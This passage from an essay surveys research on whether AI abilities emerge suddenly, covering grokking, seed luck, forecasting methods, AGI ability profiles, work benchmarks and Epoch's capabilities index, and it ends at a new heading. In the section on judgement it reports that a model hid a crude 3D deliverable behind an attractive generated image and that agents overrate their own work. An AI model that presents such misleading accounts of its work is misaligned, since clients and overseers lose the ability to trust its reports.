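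Once they knew the mechanism, they could follow its growth. They measured the network's error with only the five frequencies left in, and again with only those five taken out. Both measures changed gradually long before the jump. The network first memorised the training pairs, then slowly built the rotation mechanism alongside them. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps pushing every weight toward zero, eventually removed the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped during this cleanup, when the general mechanism was already in place. In this case the jump came from removing memorised answers that had been interfering with the mechanism, rather than from adding a last component.

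Grokking also depends on how researchers train the network, so the same task can show a sudden jump or none. Nanda and colleagues didn't get grokking without weight decay or some similar pressure toward simpler solutions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally occur. They also eliminated it on the kind of artificial problem where it is normally seen.

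### Tasks that need several skills

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied an ability that depends on several others. They trained an image generator on simple pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They left some combinations, including small blue triangles, out of the training data and then asked the generator to produce them. Three classifiers judged the shape, size and colour of each picture, and the score was the product of the probabilities they gave to the right features.

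The generator produced roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data, but it still tended to produce red, the more common colour, until about the tenth. By around the twentieth it could make blue combinations that differed from the training pictures in one feature, but it didn't produce small blue triangles, which differed in two, until around the fortieth. The score for small blue triangles then rose suddenly, although an average of the three features would have shown steady progress.

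Okawa and colleagues suggest that some of the jumps in large models happen for the same reason, and they illustrate this with a simple formula. If a network has a probability *p* of learning each missing skill at every step, and a task needs *n* skills, the chance that it can do the task after *t* steps is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If *p* is 10 percent, a network is more likely than not to be able to do a one-skill task after 7 steps, a ten-skill task after 26 and a hundred-skill task after 48. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills a task needs adds only about twenty steps.

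The formula explains why complex abilities appear late better than it explains why they appear fast. For a one-skill task, the chance of success climbs from 10 to 90 percent in about 21 steps. For a hundred-skill task, the same climb takes about 29 steps, but it looks more sudden because it starts so late. It runs from step 36 to step 65, which is less than a doubling of the training time, while the one-skill climb requires the training time to grow about twentyfold. Researchers usually plot AI performance against computing power on a scale where each interval is a multiplication by ten, and on such a chart the hundred-skill climb would look like a sudden jump.

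The pictures support the same reading. With shape and size nearly perfect, the product rises in proportion to colour, like the ten-component product when only one component is unfinished. The generator couldn't make small blue triangles earlier because it needed every feature, but the final jump was sharp because it learned the last feature quickly. This is a very small example of what the missing-gear argument requires. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models, and the pattern held only partly when they tried photographs of faces.

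### A smooth average made of jumps

If networks learn some skills suddenly, it may seem strange that their loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose an explanation. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of discrete units, which they call quanta, and that the network has either learned a given unit or not. Some units are useful far more often than others, and training finds the most useful ones first. If the *k*th most useful unit matters for a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(α+1), and every unit reduces the error equally where it matters, then a network that has learned *n* units still has an avoidable loss of roughly

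(1/n)^α

times a constant. This is a smooth curve, even though each unit arrives all at once.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, the network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to output whether three particular positions contained an odd or even number of ones. With α at 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. When a network learns the hundredth subtask, it goes from chance accuracy to solving it, but its average performance hardly changes. They found that networks learned the subtasks abruptly, at different points in training and at different network sizes, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

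The pattern is less clear in real language. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, predictions of some tokens improved abruptly at a particular model size, but most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions use many units of knowledge. They may be right, but the results would look the same if most knowledge didn't come in units. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar set of subtasks from theory and concludes that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps.

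Even so, the artificial problem shows that an average can be smooth even when every individual ability changes suddenly. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a particular dangerous ability will arrive gradually. It is better evidence that abilities won't all jump at once, since a unit that improved most predictions would cause a visible drop in the loss.

### Luck

Most scaling studies train one model of each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines things like their starting weights.

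At many sizes, the networks did either well or badly on the longer numbers, with few in between. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Anyone who trained only one network of each size would probably have reported an emergent ability.

Suppose a network's chance of success is 20 percent at one size, 50 percent at the next and 80 percent at the third. If someone trains one network of each size, there's a 64 percent chance that the results will show a single jump from failure to success, even though the chance of success rises by the same 30 percentage points at each step. The jump is equally likely to come at the second size or the third.

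This explanation differs from both earlier ones. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the jump isn't an effect of scoring. There was a real minimum, because networks with one layer never succeeded, however wide they were, while some with three layers suddenly did. But most networks didn't succeed until they were considerably larger than the minimum, so an ability may not need the size at which researchers first notice it.

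Zhao and colleagues also found the two groups in a language model. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a small Qwen model with random weights, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, some still scored near zero, while others reached at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. At higher proportions, all of them reached at least 25 percent. So a jump on MMLU can come partly from learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, because a model without this small skill scores near zero regardless of what else it knows.

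In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All the models of the two largest sizes learned it, some smaller ones never did, and the timing varied from run to run. When a model learned the task, the probability it gave to the right answer jumped between consecutive checkpoints, which were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

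The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, which select the earlier tokens it uses for each prediction. For example, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could, because the other parts it needed were already in place.

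They got an even stronger result on an artificial task where the model had to find a few relevant cells in a long sequence. On the longest sequences, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they pushed its attention toward the right cells, it began to learn within about 100 steps.

These experiments show something very like a missing gear. A small addition enables an ability that the rest of the network could already support, and training can go on for a long time without producing it. However, the addition usually involves several heads that have to work together, and it enables only one elementary ability. All the Pythia models in the study had fewer than a billion weights. Training hundreds of copies of a leading AI model would be too expensive, so nobody knows how much luck affects what such models can do.

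### Predicting an ability before it appears

A sudden jump in ability is less dangerous if people can predict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, warns that if an ability can appear after a little more training, testing checkpoints gives only limited assurance about the finished model.

Prediction is easiest once a model has begun to show an ability. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion weights and found that accuracy *Q* on a test follows computing power *C* by the rule

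−log Q = A / C^α

where *A* and α depend on the test. If ten times the computing power halves −log *Q*, for example, accuracy goes from 30 percent to 55, 74 and 86 percent with each tenfold increase. The rule predicted the results of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power, with an average error of about two percentage points over twelve tests. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to models that were already at least five points better than chance. It predicts how an ability will grow and not when it will first appear.

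Progress on other tests is less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance jumped, fell, changed direction, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small differences in method also affected the results, and a test of common sense that gave an irregular curve in one study gave a regular one in another. Better forecasting methods may make some of these changes easier to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from the records of earlier models to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard formula.

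Snell and colleagues tried the harder problem of predicting an ability that no available model yet shows. Their method uses fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of one task. They describe accuracy as staying at a base level *B* until the model's loss *L* falls below some threshold *E*, and then rising in a straight line:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

Fine-tuning raises *E*, so weaker models begin to show the ability, and fine-tuning on more examples raises *E* further. Snell and colleagues measured *E* with different numbers of fine-tuning examples, then used the results to estimate *E* for a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. They tried this on four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. In some cases they could predict *E* using models trained with a quarter of the computing power needed to reach it.

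Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked instead for an internal sign that an ability was about to appear. Induction heads, which copy from earlier text, rely on another head that attends to the previous token. In 30 small language models with identical settings, the time at which this previous-token head formed predicted almost perfectly when the copying ability would appear, typically about 15 percent of the training run in advance. Howe also trained ten models on an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and blocked the copying ability. The previous-token head still formed in all ten, giving a false alarm each time. A rule that also checked for other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

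This favours Christiano's view that a slightly worse version usually comes first. Snell and colleagues' method works because weaker models already have much of what the ability needs, even when they score no better than chance. But both methods require knowing which ability to look for, and Howe's also requires knowing the mechanism behind it, so neither would help predict a component that nobody had thought of.

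### Components the architecture can't learn

In Michaud and colleagues' model, a network learns a skill sooner if more predictions depend on it. So a component needed for nearly every task would come early, and the last ones learned would be rarely needed. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training will end with a single component that transforms the network's abilities. The exception would be a component that is widely useful but very hard to learn, as the attention patterns for long sequences were in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments.

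The reasoning covers only components that the network's architecture allows it to learn. If models of every size so far have failed at a task, they may be too small, or they may lack a component that no amount of training would give them. The performance curve is flat in both cases. For example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion weights without the architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed, so the architecture wasn't missing a component the task required.

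By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' one-layer networks failed on the longer additions because they lacked a component. A team that kept widening them would have seen no progress on those additions at any size. If it had then tried three layers, some of its networks would have succeeded at once. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a similar case, a retrieval task that networks can't solve without a minimum number of layers.

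Still, adding a layer gives a network more of something it already has. An AI system that can't form lasting memories, for example, may need a different kind of mechanism, and experiments that vary only size, data and training time can't show what would happen if it got one. Baherwani and colleagues compared some architectures on their artificial tasks. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to combine tokens in a way that depends on the input. A design called MLP-Mixer instead learns one fixed way of combining positions. It learned the first task, where the relevant positions never changed, about ten times as efficiently as a transformer, but did worse on the second, where the model had to find the same local pattern at every position. Because MLP-Mixer replaces attention, the comparison doesn't show what happens when developers add a missing mechanism and keep the rest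 of the system.

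## Current AI systems as incomplete minds

Many people now work with AI systems that lack abilities any healthy adult has. These systems never had the missing parts, unlike an injured brain or a pruned network, and their developers were trying to make them useful, whereas chimpanzees did not evolve to be useful. This makes them the closest thing to a direct test of how much a mind can do with components missing. The test requires measuring both what the systems lack and how much useful work they do anyway.

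### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) attempted the first measurement. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

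The list has ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. These are divided into narrower abilities with their own test questions, which people grade by hand. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models.

| Ability (points out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
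| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage means keeping what one has recently learned. A typical test is to summarise the end of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday. Both models scored zero, and Hendrycks and colleagues call this gap perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI.

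It accounts for less than a quarter of GPT-5's shortfall, though. Of the 43 missing points, 16 are for seeing, hearing, or holding images and sounds in mind. Another seven are for speed tests, such as reacting to a stimulus or moving a mouse pointer, which the model did slowly or not at all. So over half of the missing points were for perceiving things or reacting to them quickly.

Newer models probably score higher, but Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only these two models in August 2026. In September 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues) still used the 2025 profile to represent leading AI.

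### How one zero changes the total

Adding up the points treats the abilities as substitutes, so that a strength in mathematics makes up for a missing memory. Fourati re-scored the same profiles with the generalised mean, in which weak abilities count for more as the exponent falls. (The ordinary average for GPT-5 comes to 58 in this version.)

| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (exponent 1) | 27 | 58 |
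| Exponent 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (exponent 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (exponent −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all exponents from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

The last row is Fourati's summary score, which is low mainly because of the zero for memory storage. For GPT-5, exponents between 0 and 1 give an average of about 46. Exponents between −1 and 0 give an average of about 1, because with a negative exponent a single zero outweighs all the other scores. The summary score is the average of these two numbers, about 24.

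If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 1 percent, the ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a point, while Fourati's score would rise from 24 to about 36. Raising memory storage from 0 to 30 percent, as Fourati does in a simulation, would add three points to the ordinary average and bring Fourati's score to about 55. Hardly anyone would notice a memory that worked one time in a hundred, so most of the increase from 24 to 36 comes from the formula. If a future model's score jumps when it first remembers anything, that won't be evidence that the model has become much more capable.

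Fourati supports the stricter score by comparing it with results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's stricter score of 24 is closer than its more lenient score of 58 to the 10 to 18 percent that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. GPT-4's stricter score of 7 is close to the 6 percent it scored on another test. But a percentage on a reasoning test depends on how hard its designers made the questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

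The strict rule also gives odd results when Fourati applies it within a single ability. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement, so its auditory score falls from 60 to nearly 0, even though a person who can't keep a beat can still follow a conversation.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's whole profile of scores, not just the total, because a kind of amnesia would severely limit a system that scored 90 percent overall but had no memory storage. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, since a system that scored 90 percent for speed would get nine points for it even if it could retain nothing. Both are reasonable points about what should count as general intelligence, but they don't show how much work such a system can do.

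### Human abilities and machine components

These ten abilities also may not be an AI's components. The theory behind them came from studying how people differ from one another. An ability that nearly all healthy adults have to a similar degree would hardly show up in that research, yet an AI could lack it.

The patient EVR kept a high IQ after his operation but couldn't hold down a job, which shows that IQ tests can miss whether someone can act without an examiner's direction. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a similar gap in the AGI definition, which leaves out independent action and doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

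The categories may also count one weakness several times. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes a visual IQ test on which leading models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures. They scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text, which put them above most people. Models also did much worse on some logic puzzles after an engineer enlarged them without changing their logic. Poor perception can therefore lower a model's scores for reasoning, working memory and speed as well as vision. Someone who read the profile as a list of faulty parts might look for four repairs when better perception would bring most of the improvement.

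The way abilities are grouped can change an AI model's score substantially. Jolakoski and colleagues reduced the profile to two broad abilities, reasoning and acquired knowledge, and compared the result with a human baseline. The same model scored 54 percent of the human level when they counted both kinds of long-term memory as part of knowledge, and 72 percent when they left both out.

Hendrycks and colleagues have good reason to test narrow abilities separately, because a system's strengths can otherwise mask its weaknesses. The resulting profile helps show how an AI differs from a person. But an AI that does a job in an unusual way has still done the job, so the profile can't replace tests of actual work.

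### Solved tests and unfinished jobs

By late 2026, the best systems had reached top scores on some tests that had looked very hard for them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Results on paid work are much more mixed.

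| Test | What the system has to do | Leading score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games without instructions | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath, hardest level | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting | 75.5% |
| Epoch's staff tasks (October 2026) | Work such as graphic design and planning research | 65% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional workflows | 45.9% |
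| Remote Labor Index (July 2026) | Complete freelance projects | 15.8% |

The scoring rules differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The test with the lowest figure is probably the most realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each on average. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then decide whether it is at least as good as the professional's.

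The best rate was 2.5 percent when the index came out. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for its Fable 5. Fable 5 costs more to run, so its budget was $150 a project instead of $50. Even its better work had flaws a client would notice. For example, its redesign of an engagement ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

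Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives some idea of why whole jobs are so much harder. The leading system, one of Google's Gemini 4 models, averaged 77.4 percent on 122 tasks but fully passed only 45.9 percent of them. Much of the work in a failed task may therefore be right, but it can still be a failure for a client who needs a finished product, just as one wrong token can make a whole answer wrong.

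Systems do better on shorter pieces of professional work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* list a top score of 75.5 percent on tasks that take a professional several hours. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on the kind of work that the research group Epoch AI does every week. Earlier models had failed every task in a smaller trial in February, but by October GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

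These results fall between the two extreme answers to the component question. Of ten abilities, GPT-5 was strong in four, scored 60 percent or below in five, and lacked one. If losing two components in ten left a mind working very badly, a system with this profile should have been almost useless, yet the best language models of 2025 did well enough on olympiad problems in mathematics and programming to earn gold medals. But a system that is far better than most people at mathematics and still fails five out of six freelance projects isn't simply a slightly less capable person. A system with missing components can still be useful, but it is much less useful for work it has to carry from beginning to end.

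### Notes, search and long contexts as a memory

Systems without long-term memory use substitutes. The simplest is a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A programmer can load an entire codebase into it, and the model then works as though it remembered the code. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say that relying on long context windows is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

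Another substitute is an outside store of notes or documents that the system can search. This also makes up for unreliable recall of facts from training. *Beyond Recall* (2026) cites scores of 68 to 85 percent for such add-ons on LongMemEval, a test of answering questions about earlier conversations. Those scores are far above zero, but if a system retrieves each fact correctly 85 percent of the time, then on a task that depends on five facts it retrieves all five correctly only 44 percent of the time.

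LongMemEval tests abilities beyond simple recall, including combining facts from several conversations, noticing when a fact has changed, and admitting when nothing relevant is in memory, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The guide adds that a system with perfect recall can still fail if it retrieves the wrong material or fills the context window with too much material. So the substitute needs some judgement about what is relevant, and a system may lack that too.

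Every answer in LongMemEval is something that somebody said, but much of what people learn at work is never put into words. After a year, an accountant knows which clients send incomplete records and has become quicker at spotting the problem. A note can record the names of those clients fairly well. It can also record advice on spotting incomplete records, but reading advice every morning isn't the same as having practiced. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a solution might be a small module of extra weights that keeps changing as the system gains experience.

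The substitutes for memory are good enough that missing memory doesn't seem to be the main reason systems fail freelance projects. If it were, longer projects would probably go worse. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as human completion time rises, and may even rise slightly. Models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A success rate of 15.8 percent is only about 38 projects, so the pattern could change as models improve.

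However, the index can't show what happens over months. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes its tasks, and those of two similar tests, as well defined and relatively self-contained. Everything the worker needs is in the brief and the files. An employee with no long-term memory would do best at this kind of work, much as Molaison did well on an IQ test.

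### Did narrow programs win every test?

General-purpose models hold the top places on the work tests described here, although Goertzel and Wigmore's stronger hypothesis was that for any given task, a much simpler specialised program would beat a general system with six of its ten components. A specialised program can render a ring design, but it can't read a client's email, choose the settings and check the result against a photograph.

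Their hypothesis also left out the possibility that a general system might use the specialised programs as well as compete with them. The agents tested on the Remote Labor Index had access to more than 30 professional applications, including software for 3D modelling, video and music.

Specialised systems still sometimes outperform general ones. Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that voice models from a start-up, Sesame AI, were far better than those of the leading AI companies. They thought the large companies hadn't made audio a priority. This suggests that a specialised system can beat a general one in an area where the general system's developers have made little effort, but it isn't evidence that incomplete general systems will inevitably do worse.

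Goertzel and Wigmore could answer that language models aren't the kind of system they meant. Their reasoning was about separately built components that have to cooperate, as in OpenCog, whereas training adjusts all of a language model's weights together. The hypothesis could then still hold for designs like OpenCog, but it wouldn't apply to the only general systems that have become widely useful.

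Goertzel's other prediction has been more accurate. He expected AGI programs to do very poorly on a wide range of unannounced tasks until they were complete enough, and then to make a large jump. ARC-AGI-3 is close to such a test. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, the test has 135 unfamiliar environments, and human testers solved them all on their first try without instructions. When the test launched, every leading model scored below 1 percent. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 percent, and then GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent.

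Part of that leap comes from the scoring, which squares a system's efficiency. A model that takes ten times as many steps as a person gets 1 percent, so one that solved every level in 15 times as many steps would get about 0.44 percent, almost exactly GPT-5.5's score. The earlier models were slow, but they also made reasoning errors. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 160 attempts in which models abandoned correct ideas, held on to wrong ones, or understood an action's local effect but misunderstood the environment as a whole.

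Comparing two models can't show whether the ability to work out unfamiliar situations arrived suddenly or grew in between, and OpenAI's results don't identify a component that made the difference. If that ability had been the last missing part, a model that had mastered it should have become good at nearly everything. But GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam and scored 65 percent on Epoch's test. These results are evidence against one popular candidate for the last missing part, although ARC-AGI-3 may capture only a small part of learning in general.

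### What is still missing

The remaining candidates include continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Khoja and Hiscott, one of whom helped write the AGI definition, went through GPT-5's weaknesses one at a time. They thought only continual learning needed a breakthrough, and that ordinary research and engineering would probably fix the other weaknesses, including perception, speed and hallucination (stating false information as fact). They thought this breakthrough would be about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, well short of a new paradigm. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and 80 percent by the end of 2030.

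Others expected a longer wait or a different obstacle. Khoja and Hiscott cite Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who put AGI about a decade away. They also cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has argued that an intuitive grasp of how the physical world behaves may need more fundamental advances. At the time, the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by contrast, thought continual learning might need only ideas close to existing ones, such as updating a model's weights while it works.

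Learning from a few examples used to be a strong candidate for the ability that AI systems are missing. It has been a weaker candidate since models mastered ARC-AGI-3, at least for learning within a single session. Retaining what was learned after the session ends is a separate ability, so continual learning remains a candidate.

Judgement is harder to define, but there are some measurements of it. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. It also built an automated judge of whether deliverables were acceptable. The judge matched the average human verdict on the older models it was tuned on, but it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 covered for a crude 3D model by supplying an attractive picture from an image generator, though anyone who opened the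 3D file would have seen the problem.

The Center thinks the judge failed because it was bad at operating the software it needed to inspect the files. If so, its apparently poor judgement partly reflects the same problems with perception and computer use. Results improved when a second agent criticised each draft like a demanding client, so judgement, like memory, seems to have a partial substitute. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the gaps in the newest models no longer consist of simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. This makes it harder to name the missing component and harder for developers to supply it.

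### Whether continual learning would cause a jump

Giving GPT-5 a perfect long-term memory would have raised its total score from 57 to 67 but left many other weaknesses. As developers fix those, memory could fall further behind the other abilities. The missing-gear argument is strongest in that situation, so continual learning deserves to be taken more seriously as a final component now than it did in 2025.

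Suppose a new employee handles 50 percent of a job's tasks well in the first week and 95 percent after a year, while an AI that can't learn handles 70 percent throughout. The AI is better at first, but an employer who needs 90 percent can never hand the job over to it. If the AI could learn as the employee does, it might meet that standard within months, and developers could pass on what one copy had learned to all the others, which isn't possible with a person's experience. The ability to learn on the job could therefore make AI suddenly more useful across many jobs, even if the system seemed hardly different on its first day.

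How suddenly continual learning would improve AI depends on how well its first version works. An early version might be slow, or might damage older skills as it adds new ones, and companies would probably sell it anyway if it worked somewhat better than notes. Notes and long contexts also already provide some of the gain. If they bring the AI in the example from 70 to 80 percent, only half of the distance to 90 is left for continual learning to cover. A jump would require continual learning to go from not worth using to very good within one or two releases. The large sums at stake make that less likely, although a difficult research problem can stay unsolved for a long time despite heavy funding.

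### When the last weakness disappears

Uneven abilities could also cause a jump. To replace a person at some task, a system needs a minimum level of every ability the task uses. By the time its weakest ability reaches that level, its others may be far above it. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. Bicycle safety could then improve suddenly when such cars become common. By the same reasoning, the first AI without any weak component would be far above human level in most respects.

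GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and the AGI score can't go higher than a well-educated adult's. A system that reached 100 percent by fixing its weaknesses would therefore probably be much more capable than that adult.

AI Impacts replies that a technology replacing another kind is always likely to be uneven in this way, but large jumps are still rare. It also argues that people can combine their own abilities with a machine's before it can replace them. Drivers have used computers to navigate for years, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation. Similarly, a mathematician can use an AI's strength in mathematics now and supply whatever it lacks.

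AI Impacts acknowledges that the second reply has a limit, because some of an AI's strengths are no use to a person who has to stay involved. If a computer can react very quickly but can't steer safely, a human driver can't use its quick reactions.

Among AI's strengths, this matters most for speed. If an AI does 90 percent of a job almost instantly and a person does the rest at the usual pace, the job gets done at most ten times faster. At 99 percent, it gets done at most a hundred times faster, and once the person isn't needed, only the machine's own speed limits the work. For now, the work people have to do includes checking, since the Center's automated judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as it should have. A system that could reliably check its own work might therefore speed up a great deal without improving at anything else. The change would be more gradual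 if people handed over the checking for one kind of work at a time. That seems likely, because a program that has to pass a set of tests is much easier to check than a building plan or an advertisement.

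## Whether measured AI progress has been smooth

Researchers have measured AI models closely enough since 2023 to check whether progress has been smooth so far, though nobody can yet observe what happens when AI's last weakness disappears. A single test is of little use for judging smoothness, because the first models to take it often score close to zero and later ones soon get nearly everything right. Two measures cover a longer period. One combines many tests into an index, and the other estimates how long a task a model can complete.

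### How the index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that took several of them, then gives models more credit for doing well on the harder ones. It can therefore compare models that never took the same test.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*. Each test also has a steepness *α*, and the expected score is

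1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the difficulty is 150 and *α* is 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 should score 27 percent and a model at 155 should score 73 percent. If *α* is 0.5, the same two models should score 8 and 92 percent. So when the index rises steadily, scores on any test with a high *α* rise suddenly.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales the other scores to match. It also refits the whole index as new results come in, and Globaia, a site that charts the data, warns that this can move earlier scores by a few points.

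### A change of pace in 2024

In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models two years earlier. Thirteen models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and all scored within 2.2 points of the line, which is less than two months of progress. They are this close partly because Epoch fitted the line to those same models, but a model half a year ahead of the others would still have stood out.

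The earlier record is less regular. Models that don't reason at length improved by only 6 points a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes how long GPT-4 kept the highest score. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus, 352 days later, by 0.3 points. GPT-4 may also have been a large jump. It scored 13 points more than the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months after it, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the pace of the time. But Epoch's trend starts with GPT-4, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

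The arrival of reasoning models is easier to measure. On the day the first ones came out, the new trend line was at 137.3 and the old one was at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether this break was real. It fitted eight curves to the early data for each of four measures, including a single straight line, two separate lines and a curve that rises to infinity, and compared how well each predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change.

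Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so we can't really tell from the data whether the pace changed suddenly or gradually. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to do better. Progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

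Reasoning models are the closest example so far of adding a missing component to a working system. Their arrival brought a jump equal to nine months of progress, and progress then continued at more than twice the old pace. This fits the pattern AI Impacts found in older technologies, where lasting changes of pace usually came with a jump, but this jump was far smaller than the missing-gear argument requires. One likely reason is that earlier models could reason step by step when users asked them to, so a weaker version of the component was already in use. Epoch cautions that companies made several changes within the same few months, including much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

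### How long a task AI can finish

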